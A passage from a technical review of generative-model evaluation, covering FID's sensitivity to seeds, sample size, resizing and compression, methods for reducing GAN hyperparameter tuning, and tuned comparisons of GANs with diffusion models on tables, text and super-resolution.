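If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or 1.84%. Under a Gaussian distribution, two runs of the same method differ by more than 1.96 times this amount only 5% of the time. Two single runs must therefore differ by 1.96 × 1.84%, about 3.6%, to be told apart at the 95% level. Lower thresholds give false alarms much more often:

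| Smallest gap accepted as real | Chance that two identical methods differ by at least that much |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% |

At an FID of 15, a gap of 3.6% is 0.54 points. Dufour and colleagues say that published methods at that level routinely differ by 0.1 points.

The 3.6% threshold applies to SiT on ImageNet, and Dufour and colleagues call the 1.3% seed spread behind it a calibration for that combination, not a universal constant. The general rule is that the gap must be 2.77 times the seed spread (1.96 × √2), which makes the threshold higher for GANs. The NS GAN on CIFAR-10 needs a gap of about 6% with the 2023 spread and 9% with the 2018 one, and StyleGAN2, with a spread of 3.7%, needs about 10%. *Feature Quantization Improves GAN Training* reported a 0.12-point gain over StyleGAN2, which is only 3.6%, so a change of seed could easily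 account for it if the spread on full-size faces is similar. Averaging several runs of each method lowers the threshold.

### Which images go into the score

Two groups can also get different FIDs for the same generator, because FID compares generated images with a reference set, and papers differ in the reference set and the number of generated images they use. Kurach and colleagues found three conventions in the GAN literature. Some papers compared 50,000 training images with 50,000 generated ones. Others compared 10,000 test images with 5,000 generated ones and used their own implementation of FID. Lucic and colleagues compared 10,000 test images with 10,000 generated ones. According to Kurach and colleagues, the resulting scores differ by more than 10% in some cases, which is more than the seed spread of most GANs.

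The number of images compared also affects the score that real images get. Lucic and colleagues compared 10,000 real CIFAR-10 training images with 10,000 real test images and got an FID of 5.19. Kurach and colleagues got 12.6 for real celebrity faces, with 3,000 images in each set. The generator in *Midpoint Generative Models* scores 2.27 on CIFAR-10, less than half of what real images scored under the 2018 convention. This doesn't mean its images are better than photographs, because recent papers usually use 50,000 images, which lowers the score.

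### The bias from finite samples

FID computed from a finite number of images is too high on average. Suppose a generator's true mean for some feature is exactly right. The average over N generated images will still be slightly too high or too low. The formula squares this error, so errors in both directions raise the score instead of canceling.

Chong and Forsyth showed that this excess is about K/N, where K depends on the generator. For a single Gaussian feature, K is about σg² + σrσg/2, where σr and σg are the standard deviations of the real and generated data. In the earlier one-feature example, the real data had a standard deviation of 1, and generators with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.4 both had a true FID of 0.41. K is about 0.66 for the first generator and 2.66 for the second. Scored on 20 samples each, they would get about 0.44 and 0.54, so the generator with too little variety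 would look better.

With one feature, this excess is negligible after a few hundred samples, but FID uses 2,048 features, and the excess adds up across them. Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet photographs and got 4.13 with 10,000 images and 0.85 with 50,000. If the excess is K/N, where N is the number of images, these scores imply that K is about 41,000. The excess would then account for 0.82 of the 0.85 points, and the remaining 0.03 is close to the 0 that images from the reference set should get.

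Using the same number of images for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because FID's finite-sample bias differs between models. Chong and Forsyth showed this with two GANs of the same architecture from separate training runs. The first GAN had the better FID at one sample size, the two tied at another, and the second had the better FID at a third. They concluded that generators should not be compared by FID at a fixed sample size.

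That is too strict for large gaps. If two ImageNet generators had K values around 41,000 that differed by 10%, the bias would favor one by 0.08 points at 50,000 images and 0.41 at 10,000. It couldn't explain the 25-point gap on CelebA, but it could reverse a ranking based on a difference of a tenth of a point.

Their remedy uses the K/N rule. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on subsets of different sizes from 5,000 upward, plot the scores against 1/N, fit a straight line and take its value at 1/N = 0. As a check, they used 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000 and came very close to the measured value. They also drew the generator's random inputs from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than independent random draws, and this lowered StyleGAN's resampling spread from 0.041 to 0.035. Extrapolation removes the bias from a trained network's score, but we can't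 use it to learn how another training run would have turned out.

Others, such as Jayasumana (2024) in *Rethinking FID*, have proposed replacing FID with a score that doesn't have this bias. An older unbiased alternative is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same Inception features. Kurach and colleagues ranked their models by FID and by KID and found correlations above 0.99, but on celebrity faces only two of the five best models by FID were also among the five best by KID.

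### Resizing and compression

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the scoring code has to resize images of any other size. When it shrinks an image from 1024 by 1024 pixels, each new pixel replaces about 12 old ones, and a sound method averages over all of them. Parmar and colleagues found that the usual FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries, instead use a fixed-width filter that covers only a few neighboring pixels however much the image shrinks. This leaves jagged edges and noisy hair in the resized images.

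Parmar and colleagues scored one StyleGAN2 generator of 1024 by 1024 pixel faces with several resizing methods:

| Resizing method for the generated images | FID, real photographs resized with the sound bicubic filter | FID, real photographs resized the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic, filter widens as needed | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Bilinear, filter widens as needed | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| Bilinear, fixed width (PyTorch and TensorFlow) | 7.45 | 2.75 |
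| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The middle column shows what happens when the two sets of images are processed with different code. This mistake is easy to make because groups often download the statistics of the real images and compute only those of their generated images. A mismatch raised the score from 2.98 to 7.45, while recent methods on these faces typically differed by less than 1 point. Processing both sets with the same code keeps the error small but doesn't remove it. The unsound filters gave scores up to 10% lower for this generator, and 12 to 16% lower on a set of faces from museum artworks.

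The method used to resize the training photographs has a similar effect. Parmar and colleagues shrank the FFHQ photographs to 256 by 256 pixels with four different methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The sound filter gave the score of 6.21 above, and the two fixed-width filters gave 5.08 and 5.13. Picking the nearest pixel produced the worst-looking training images but the best (lowest) score, 4.82. Parmar and colleagues suspect that properly shrunk photographs are harder to imitate because they keep more detail.

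JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, can change FID even when nobody can see the difference. Parmar and colleagues saved real faces at JPEG quality 75, the default in a popular image library, and measured an FID of about 21 against uncompressed copies of the same faces. StyleGAN2's generated faces scored around 3. Compression improved the score on photographs of churches, which the dataset's creators had already stored as JPEG files. StyleGAN2's churches scored 4.00 uncompressed and 3.48 after compression at quality 87, a 13% improvement with no change to the model. That is larger than the roughly 10% gap needed to tell two single StyleGAN2 runs apart.

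These differences don't shift every model's score by the same amount. Parmar and colleagues found that the resizing method could change which checkpoint scored best for a GAN that turns pictures of horses into zebras. The choice of filter could also change which StyleGAN2 variant scored best on a set of 2,000 faces. They released a library, clean-fid, that applies one reliable filter throughout.

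## Can GANs be made to need less tuning?

Several methods aim to make GANs train well over a wider range of settings, so that a good result takes fewer tries and depends less on how long someone searched. Spectral normalization limits the discriminator's slope without adding a penalty weight to tune. A scheduler from 2023 adjusts the discriminator's learning rate during training, and R3GAN, by Huang and colleagues, changes the loss. Each method reduced failures or the number of tries in its developers' tests, but none removed the need for a search. The best penalty weight for R3GAN still varies greatly between datasets.

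### Limiting the slope without a penalty weight

Each layer of a discriminator multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose a discriminator has three layers with largest singular values of 3, 2 and 4, and the functions between the layers stretch nothing. A change of size 1 in the image can change the score by at most 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its own largest singular value, which lowers this limit to 1 without adding a penalty weight for the user to choose.

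A gradient penalty has the same purpose but adds a loss term whose weight the user has to choose. Kurach and colleagues compared it with spectral normalization in the search that began with 24 published settings. These combined three learning rates (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.001), two penalty weights (1 and 10) and four combinations of momentum and discriminator steps. Bayesian optimization then proposed ten new settings at a time for 12 rounds, once with one discriminator step per generator step and once with five. To draw the best-of-k curves, they simulated a person with limited computing time who tries published settings first and then searches for new ones. They ran this simulation 1,000 times and averaged the best scores. The earlier figures of six tries for the gradient penalty and two for spectral normalization to get below an FID of 100 come from one of these curves.

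Two details of the search helped spectral normalization. Some of the published settings came from the paper that introduced it, so they may have suited it unusually well. Spectral normalization also has no penalty, so the penalty weight has no effect on it and only 12 of the 24 settings are distinct. An FID of 100 is a poor score, so the figures of six and two tries mostly show how quickly each method avoids bad results.

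Spectral normalization also improved the images with the NS GAN, Wasserstein and least-squares losses, and in both types of network tested. But Kurach and colleagues concluded that neither spectral normalization nor the gradient penalty fully solved the stability problem, and the user still has to choose learning rates, momentum and the number of discriminator steps. They found that using both methods together beat using neither, but took a lot of computation for a fairly small gain. A penalty can still help partly because the usual way of normalizing convolutional layers doesn't keep the slope strictly below 1.

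The limit is even less reliable in transformers. Their attention layers weigh image patches by how well they match, and the output can change arbitrarily fast even when every weight matrix has a largest singular value of 1. Li, You and Huang (2026) ran into this in *ROAD* when they used an adversarial loss alone to turn SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. Training collapsed with a plain transformer in the discriminator. It worked, with an FID of 14.54, once they added spectral normalization, capped the attention scores and put small learned multipliers on each block.

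### A learning rate that follows the loss

If a GAN's generator matches the data exactly, the best discriminator returns ½ for every image, and its loss is log 4, about 1.386. Hazimeh and Ponomareva built a scheduler that uses this value to adjust the discriminator's learning rate during training. When the loss is well below 1.386, the discriminator separates real from generated images easily, so the scheduler lowers the rate. When the loss is above 1.386, the discriminator separates them poorly, so the scheduler raises the rate. The generator's rate stays fixed.

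Let V be a running average of the discriminator's loss and V* the ideal loss. After every batch, the scheduler multiplies the discriminator's base learning rate by one of these factors:

if V ≥ V*: min(f_max^((V − V*)/x_max), f_max)

if V < V*: max(h_min^((V* − V)/x_min), h_min)

By default, f_max = 2, h_min = 0.1, and x_max and x_min are both a tenth of V*, or 0.139. The rate can therefore range from a tenth of its original value, when the loss is 1.248 or less, to double that value, when the loss is 1.525 or more.

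Suppose the running average is 1.320 and the loss on the next batch is 0.920. The new batch has a weight of 5%, so the average becomes 0.95 × 1.320 + 0.05 × 0.920 = 1.300. This is 0.086 below the ideal, or 62% of the way to the lower limit. The factor is 0.1^0.62 ≈ 0.24, which reduces a base learning rate of 0.0002 to about 0.000048 for the next update.

The method assumes that GANs whose loss is closer to the ideal make better images. Hazimeh and Ponomareva trained GANs on MNIST with 100 random settings and found a moderate to strong rank correlation between FID and the distance from the ideal loss. They also noted that a discriminator whose weights are all zero has the ideal loss, but the generator learns nothing from it. The loss is therefore a useful guide only when the GAN already trains reasonably well.

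They then tested the scheduler on the NS GAN, LSGAN and WGAN with four image sets, 100 random settings for each combination and five seeds per setting, which makes 6,000 runs. They did this with and without the scheduler, and repeated both with separately tuned learning rates for the two networks. With the reruns of the best settings, the study trained over 25,000 GANs and took about six years of GPU time. These are the average FIDs over 100 reruns:

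| Model | CIFAR-10, no scheduler | CIFAR-10, scheduler | CelebA, no scheduler | CelebA, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS GAN | 42.1 | 41.1 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| LSGAN | 68.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 14.5 |
| WGAN | 49.9 | 41.8 | 23.4 | 17.1 |

The largest gain apart from LSGAN's is 27%, for WGAN on CelebA. LSGAN improved mostly because none of its runs with the scheduler failed. On CelebA, a GAN with the scheduler also needed only about a tenth of the tuning budget.

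The scheduler's gain for the NS GAN on CIFAR-10 is real but only 1 point, about as large as the spread across seeds for either version. If someone trained each version once, the scheduler would look worse about 23% of the time.

The scheduler also changes which loss gives the lowest FID. Without it, the NS GAN has the lowest FID on both image sets and LSGAN has the highest. With it, LSGAN has the lowest on both, although the three models are then within 0.9 points of each other on CIFAR-10. Someone comparing the losses at a constant learning rate would have blamed the least-squares loss for a problem that a simple learning-rate rule can fix.

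It is less clear that the scheduler works by holding the loss near its ideal value. After training with it, the NS GAN's loss on CelebA was still 0.24 away from the ideal, beyond the 0.139 at which the factor reaches its limit. For WGAN, the factor reaches its limit at a distance of 0.1, and the loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.83 away. In these runs, the discriminator's learning rate was probably a tenth or double its base value for much of training. Part of the benefit could come from giving the two networks different rates. But the scheduler also did better at most tuning budgets when Hazimeh and Ponomareva tuned the two rates separately, so different rates can't explain all of the benefit.

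The scheduler has four settings, plus the weight in the running average. Hazimeh and Ponomareva chose the four from eight combinations on MNIST and reused them on the other three image sets, which is good evidence that they carry over between small images. They varied each setting only on MNIST, where the scheduler improved the NS GAN and WGAN over a more than tenfold range of values, but LSGAN became unreliable when f_max exceeded 5 and did badly when x_min or x_max was below 0.02. Every image in the study was 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, and no model used a gradient penalty or spectral normalization. In domain adaptation the ideal loss, V*, depends on λ, so V* also had to be tuned.

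*Deciding When to Switch* (2026) applies a similar idea to the number of updates. A running statistical test determines when to stop updating one network and switch to the other, with each turn lasting between 1 and 10 updates. This removes the fixed ratio of discriminator to generator steps but adds new parameters, which the paper selects separately for two loss functions because the discriminator's scores behave differently under each. To save computing time, the paper searches over only the parameters on the discriminator's side.

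### R3GAN's paired loss

The discriminator in an NS GAN judges every image on its own. The generator can then satisfy it by moving all its images just past a single boundary, even if they all look alike. R3GAN instead uses a loss that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, which compares each generated image with a real one. If high scores mean "real", the generator's loss on a pair is

log(1 + e^(D(x) − D(G(z))))

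where D now stands for the raw score. Take a generated image with a score of 3, which has a loss of only about 0.05 in the NS GAN. In the paired loss, if the real image scores 5, the loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13. The generator keeps receiving a strong push as long as real images score higher than its own.

Earlier work had proved that the paired loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data. That doesn't guarantee that training will find the right solution, and on the Dirac-GAN, training with the paired loss circles exactly as it does with the original loss. Huang and colleagues therefore added R1 and R2. They extended the convergence proof of Mescheder and colleagues to the paired loss, but the proof still covers only training that starts close to the solution. It doesn't specify a learning rate, a penalty weight or how close training must start, so it doesn't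 shorten a hyperparameter search.

Their test used stacked digits, images that each contain three handwritten digits, which allows 1,000 possible combinations. A digit classifier counts how many of these the generator produces. With R1 alone, the paired loss diverged at every γ they tried, and the original loss also diverged. With both penalties, the original loss produced 693 combinations and the paired loss produced all 1,000. Just before training failed, the discriminator's slope at generated images grew sharply. R1 acts only at real images, and early in training the generated images lie far from them, so a strong discriminator can be flat at real images and very steep at generated ones.

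This is good evidence that R2 can prevent a failure that no value of γ fixes, but it comes from one small network without normalization layers. StyleGAN2 trains on photographs with R1 but not R2, helped by several other stabilizing features.

Recent work such as *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) still builds on older GAN designs, so it matters whether the paired loss helps there too. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) tried a relativistic loss, the family that includes the paired loss, with an older convolutional network and found it less stable than WGAN. On MNIST, the relativistic loss had an average FID of 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3 over five seeds and three sets of images per seed, which means that some seeds failed badly while others did well. Adding a light gradient penalty didn't help (FID 111.5). These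 results fit the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which the penalties provide the stability.

### How much of the gain came from the loss?

In the ablation mentioned earlier, which used runs of 5 million images each, Huang and colleagues removed all of StyleGAN2's extra features and then rebuilt it in steps.

| Step | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Extra features removed | 12.46 |
| Paired loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
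| Modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| Wider layers with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after the features were removed, or 15%, and the new networks account for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss made the other changes possible by stabilizing training. The stacked-digits results make that plausible, but the ablation can't confirm it because it doesn't include a run of the final network with the old loss.

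These results have no error bars, because each run takes days or weeks. On these faces, the FIDs of two single StyleGAN2 runs must differ by about 10% before the random seed becomes an unlikely explanation. Switching to the paired loss improved FID by 6.5%, and the final model beat StyleGAN2 by 6.3%, so the seed could explain either difference. The new networks lowered FID from 11.65 to 7.05, which is far more than 10%.

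### The settings R3GAN still needs

Huang and colleagues present R3GAN as evidence against the common view that GANs are difficult to train. For their published scores, however, they tuned the settings and used a burn-in phase, an early part of training in which the learning rate, γ and other values move gradually to their final levels. Their appendix lists different values for each dataset:

| Images | γ, start to end | Burn-in, millions of images | Full length, millions of images | Final chance of altering an image |
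|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked digits | 1 to 0.1 | 2 | 10 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 to 0.005 | 20 | 250 | 0.55 |
| Faces, 64 by 64 | 2 to 0.2 | 20 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 | 150 to 15 | 20 | 200 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 0.5 to 0.05 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 1 to 0.1 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

R3GAN's final γ varies 3,000-fold, from 0.005 to 15. StyleGAN2's rule for a first guess, γ = 0.0002 · N / M, gives much smaller values. The final γ is 12.5 times the rule's value on CIFAR-10, 293 times on the larger faces and 1,000 times on the smaller ImageNet images. This ratio varies 80-fold between datasets, so multiplying the rule by a constant to allow for R3GAN's different loss and network would not be enough.

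R3GAN used the same learning rate schedule, falling from 0.0002 to 0.00005, on all five photograph datasets. Its schedule for Adam's β2 was also the same across datasets. Earlier GANs often needed a new learning rate for every dataset, so R3GAN needed less tuning here, even if another learning rate might have scored slightly better.

With one learning-rate schedule, R3GAN trains without diverging on datasets of very different sizes, which supports part of the claim. We don't know whether it needs fewer tries than other GANs, because Huang and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried or show a best-of-k curve. Some untested choices also mattered a great deal. For example, applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a common way to save time, slightly worsened FID on photographs but made training on stacked digits fail completely.

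### R3GAN on other people's data

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN on about 3,600 time-lapse images of human embryos. They began with the settings for 256 by 256 pixel faces but shortened training to 300,000 images. The best FID was about 259. They then changed the schedules step by step:

| Schedule | Best FID |
|---|---|
| γ falls from 150 to 15 during the first 20% of training | 259 |
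| Same fall, slowed down so that it is incomplete when training ends | 70 |
| γ stays at 75 | 66.7 |
| γ rises from 15 to 150 | 60.0 |
| γ rises from 7 to 75 | 57 |
| γ rises from 5 to 40 | 36 |

The last two models also altered more images late in training, and the last one trained for 750,000 images, so γ doesn't explain all of their gain. The starting settings were a harsh test because they were meant for 70,000 face photographs and a run of 200 million images. Still, anyone who used R3GAN as a baseline with those settings would have reported an FID seven times worse than the tuned one.

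*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) used R3GAN's loss in a baseline for predicting the states an agent will reach. That paper, too, tried several penalty weights and schedules before settling on a linear decrease from 0.05 to 0.005, the same endpoints R3GAN used on CIFAR-10.

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* uses the paired loss with a cheaper approximation of R1 and R2, and it removes one search with a formula. In a network with more channels per layer, the same learning rate changes the output more. The rule divides the rate by the same factor by which the width grows:

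rate = base rate × base width / width

The smallest model has 384 channels and a rate of 0.0004, so the next, with 768, gets 0.0002, and the largest, with 1,152, gets 0.000133. The paper tests the rule by swapping the rates of the two smaller models. The FIDs below come from only 5,000 images, so they are not comparable with the usual scores.

| Learning rate | 384 channels | 768 channels |
|---|---|---|
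| 0.0004 | 22.1 | 56.7 |
| 0.0002 | 26.4 | 15.6 |

The larger model diverged at a learning rate of 0.0004 and looked far worse than the smaller one, but it was clearly better at its own rate. Changing the learning rate by a factor of two was enough to reverse the ranking, and the rule avoids this without a search at each size. The other settings were the same for every size, so most of the tuning falls on the smallest model, which takes the least compute.

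The penalty weight there still follows a schedule set by hand, at 0.1 for the first 40 passes through ImageNet and 10 for the last 20. R3GAN lowers its weight tenfold early in training, while Pan and colleagues raised theirs eightfold. The three penalties and datasets differ, so the weights can't be compared directly, but researchers who build on R3GAN's loss don't yet agree even on whether γ should rise or fall during training.

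### Sensitivity reported by newer models

Some recent papers report how their scores change with their own settings, so readers can check claims of easy tuning. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* adds a loss that pulls the generator towards a running average of its own weights. It tests three strengths of this loss and three averaging speeds on 256 by 256 pixel faces. All nine combinations beat the baseline's FID of 3.90, and the best scored 2.74.

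The fact that all nine combinations won is much stronger evidence than the best score alone, since the best of nine benefits from the extra tries. The best combination had the largest weight and the slowest averaging in the grid, so a better one may lie outside it. The default setting scored 3.15 in the main experiment and 3.21 in the grid, which suggests that scores vary little between seeds, although two runs are too few to establish this.

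Li and colleagues did a similar check on their penalty weight. Their discriminator returns many scores per image, one for each patch at several levels of detail. The usual R1 averages these scores before measuring the slope, so steep slopes in opposite directions cancel and go unpenalized. Their version penalizes the slope of each score separately. Every weight they tried gave a lower FID than the averaged version's 12.08, and the best weight, 0.0075, gave 11.03.

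They evaluated FID every 500 steps and kept the checkpoint with the lowest score, so a run of 40,000 steps has 80 candidates. A setting whose score gets worse late in training can still look good this way. They had seen that decline in an earlier version of the model, which used the same random mixing of image features throughout training. Choosing a new random mixing every 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps prevented it, and the best FIDs for the three intervals were close.

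The choice of pretrained network that supplies the image features mattered more than the choice of penalty. With DINOv3, an image-recognition network, FID was 15.14 for the small version, 12.08 for the medium and 16.33 for the large. That spread is more than 4 points, compared with about 1 point between the two penalties. Li and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the generator and discriminator. They say their method improves that balance but does not fully solve the problem.

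## Do GANs still lose to other generators when every model is tuned?

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images, and papers often report that they outperform GANs by a wide margin. That margin means little if the diffusion model is new and carefully tuned while the GAN uses settings from years ago. A few studies have compared the two more equally. On tabular data, tuning the GAN as well halved the diffusion model's lead. In super-resolution, which adds detail to a small photograph, people preferred the GAN once both models were the same size. GANs for text did no better than an ordinary language model, even after tuning. For images generated from scratch, most published scores come from groups that tuned, sampled and scored their models differently.

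### Tables of data

The most careful comparison is of generators for tables, such as customer records, whose columns mix numbers and categories. *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models* (Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2024) compared five generators on 16 datasets, which had from 669 to about 290,000 training rows. CTGAN is a GAN with a Wasserstein loss, TVAE is a variational autoencoder, and TabDDPM and TabSyn are diffusion models. The fifth, SMOTE, has no neural network and makes new rows by interpolating between similar real ones.

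They split each dataset in three different ways into training, validation and test rows, and ran a separate search of up to 300 trials for every model, dataset and split. TabSyn got only 100 trials because each one was so slow. The score comes from a classifier trained to tell real rows from synthetic ones. It is the probability that the classifier finds a random synthetic row more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is ideal and 1 means that the classifier always spots the fake. These are the medians:

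| Model | Default settings | Up to 300 trials | 50 trials of at most 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| TVAE | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| TabDDPM | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| TabSyn | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

A paper that introduced the diffusion model TabDDPM, tuned it and ran CTGAN at its default settings would report a gap of 0.99 − 0.67 = 0.32. Tuning both models reduces the gap to 0.16, so half of the apparent advantage comes from tuning only one. Leaving both at their defaults gives a gap of 0.22, which still overstates TabDDPM's advantage.

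Part of CTGAN's gain came from a wider search. For CTGAN and TVAE, the search also chose how to convert numeric columns into network inputs, while the diffusion models kept their original conversion. Of the six conversions available to CTGAN, two newer ones won on most datasets, and the original was not among them. It seems right to count this change as tuning, since anyone who wants to use a GAN on a table would make it, though one could argue that new data preparation makes the GAN a new method.

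Models given the same number of trials used different amounts of computing time. The estimated median time for tuning and training was 97 minutes for CTGAN and 18 minutes for TabDDPM. Kindji and colleagues therefore ran a smaller search, with 50 trials per model and a limit of 20 minutes per trial. In that search, the diffusion models' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

That result is less conclusive than it seems. TabDDPM still had the best median, 0.72 against 0.85 for CTGAN, and a test on 16 datasets can easily miss a real difference. Much of the change came from TabSyn, which did worse than with its default settings. Its autoencoder needs long training, but the time limit allowed only 10 minutes for it, which on one dataset meant fewer than 600 passes through the data instead of the recommended 4,000. The small search also drew from narrower ranges, built from the values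 that had most often worked best in the large search on the same datasets. Fifty trials without that knowledge would probably have done worse, especially for CTGAN, which has many settings.

Kindji and colleagues also tested whether synthetic rows are useful by training a prediction model on them and scoring it on real data. Tuning raised CTGAN's median score from 0.47 to 0.69, matching tuned TabDDPM, while training on real rows gave 0.73. On the hardest quarter of cases, TabDDPM still led CTGAN, 0.58 to 0.47. This test may favor TabDDPM because, in classification tasks, it generates each row for a given value of the column to be predicted, and CTGAN doesn't.

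### Text

GANs can also lose to other generators when every model is tuned equally. In 2018 several groups hoped that a discriminator would improve text generation, since a language model learns to predict the next word from real text but continues from its own imperfect text when generating. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, compared eight text GANs with a small language model on 600,000 short sentences. They gave every model 100 random trials, with separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator. They then retrained each model's best setting seven times, because the best result of a search usually came from a lucky seed.

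They chose settings using a Fréchet distance with the same formula as FID, but computed it from lists of numbers that a network produces for sentences. Earlier papers had mostly used BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that generated text shares with real text. Human raters also scored sentences from 1 to 5.

| Model | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) | Human rating |
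|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 0.204 ± 0.005 | 3.37 ± 0.08 |
| SeqGAN-reinforce | 0.316 ± 0.005 | 0.225 ± 0.005 | 3.49 ± 0.22 |
| Conv-LSTM GAN | 1.464 ± 0.087 | 0.197 ± 0.003 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |

SeqGAN-reinforce has the best Fréchet distance of the GANs. It beats the language model on BLEU but loses to it on Fréchet distance, and raters score the two equally. BLEU can't be trusted here, because the Conv-LSTM GAN gets almost the same BLEU score as the language model despite writing sentences such as "the children is at a red man man white whiteing".

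The six GANs that write word by word start from a generator already trained as a language model, which adversarial training then adjusts. The search also found that the lowest learning rates for adversarial training gave the best Fréchet distances. A rate that low hardly changes the generator, so the best-tuned GAN was close to the language model it had started from. This makes poor hyperparameter settings a much less convincing explanation for these GANs' failures.

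Semeniuta and colleagues cautioned that they might have missed a well-behaved text GAN, and they had simplified the published designs to test one idea at a time. Later developments support their findings, since today's large language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text and don't need a discriminator.

### Super-resolution

GANs do better than diffusion models in super-resolution. Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024), in *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, suspected that diffusion models had won earlier comparisons because they were larger and trained for longer. The GAN in those comparisons was usually Real-ESRGAN, which has 17 million weights. Kuznedelev and colleagues instead built a GAN and a diffusion model from nearly the same network, with 614 and 631 million weights, and trained both on the same 17 million images. Raters compared enlarged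 versions of 244 test photographs side by side. The table gives the share of comparisons each new model won, counting a draw as half a win.

| Opponent | Opponent's weights, millions | Won by the new diffusion model | Won by the new GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-ESRGAN (GAN) | 17 | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| ResShift (diffusion) | 174 | 46.3% | 86.0% |
| DiffBIR (diffusion) | 1,683 | 51.0% | 69.0% |
| SUPIR (diffusion) | 17,846 | 37.7% | 62.7% |
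| The new GAN | 614 | 9.0% | n/a |

In the first and last rows, the diffusion model wins 85% of comparisons against the usual small GAN but only 9% against a GAN of its own size. Comparing it with only the small GAN could therefore lead one to conclude that diffusion is the better method.

The GAN's advantage over the diffusion model was smaller on photographs with added blur, noise and compression, where it won 66% of comparisons. SUPIR and DiffBIR, which build on large pretrained image generators, beat the GAN on these photographs about 70% of the time.

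Kuznedelev and colleagues trained each model until raters saw no further improvement between checkpoints. The GAN needed roughly 80,000 steps, half of them without a discriminator, and the diffusion model needed up to 620,000, so a shortage of training can't explain why the diffusion model lost. The comparison is weaker on tuning, because both models used settings from earlier work, with no search like the one on tabular data. Early tests suggested that these settings would need retuning for other model sizes.

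The automatic scores were more mixed. The GAN was better on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look (0.208 against 0.253, lower is better). The diffusion model was better on PSNR, which compares pixels directly. On CLIP-IQA, the paper reports 0.719 for the diffusion model in two tables but gives the GAN 0.826 in one and 0.706 in the other, so the winner depends on which table is right.

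In *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task*, Kopeć, Kozłowski and colleagues (2025) trained seven methods, including their own GAN-diffusion hybrid, each for 330,000 steps with 8 images per step. On faces, Real-ESRGAN had the best LPIPS at 0.169, followed by their hybrid at 0.188 and the three pure diffusion models at 0.222 to 0.328.

This design probably favors GANs. Each run used 2.6 million image samples, while the diffusion model of Kuznedelev and colleagues kept improving until about 317 million, so the diffusion models in the 2025 study may not have finished training. ResShift did worst in that study, yet in the 2024 study it had a better LPIPS than Real-ESRGAN. The two studies used different test images, so training length is only one possible reason for the difference. LPIPS may also favor super-resolution GANs, because they usually train with an extra loss that,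 like LPIPS, compares images by a neural network's features.

Super-resolution is an easy case for a GAN in one respect, because the small photograph largely determines the right answer, so a lack of variety matters less than when generating images from scratch. Kuznedelev and colleagues suspected that mode collapse would matter more in tasks where one input should lead to many different outputs.

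### Scores copied from other papers

When groups compare GANs with diffusion models that generate whole images, they usually train only their own model and copy the other scores from published work. Huang and colleagues trained R3GAN, the GAN with a paired loss and two gradient penalties, to convergence with optimized settings and compared it with published results. On 64 by 64 pixel images of faces, R3GAN scored an FID of 1.95, better than the 2.39 of EDM, a well-known diffusion model. R3GAN also generates an image in one pass through its network, while EDM needs 79.

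Two older diffusion models in the same table score 3.39 and 25.95. The three diffusion scores differ by up to 23.56 points, while R3GAN and EDM differ by 0.44. Conclusions drawn from the table about GANs and diffusion therefore depend heavily on which diffusion model one compares.

Copying a model's reported score has an advantage, because its developers probably tuned it harder than a competitor would. With a copied score, CTGAN would not have been compared at settings that hardly worked. Retraining every rival also takes too much compute when one R3GAN run on CIFAR-10 takes 32 GPU-days. But copied scores reflect the different tuning budgets, checkpoints and scoring code of many groups.

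SiT-XL/2, the largest version of the SiT diffusion model, has a published FID of 2.06 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) measured 3.83 for SiT at its recommended sampling setting. A likely reason for the difference is that the 2026 benchmark compares with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs instead of the usual training images. The one-step generator iMF-XL/2 scored 3.85 in the same benchmark, so the two are practically tied. Comparing SiT's published 2.06 with the newly measured 3.85 for iMF would make SiT appear far ahead.

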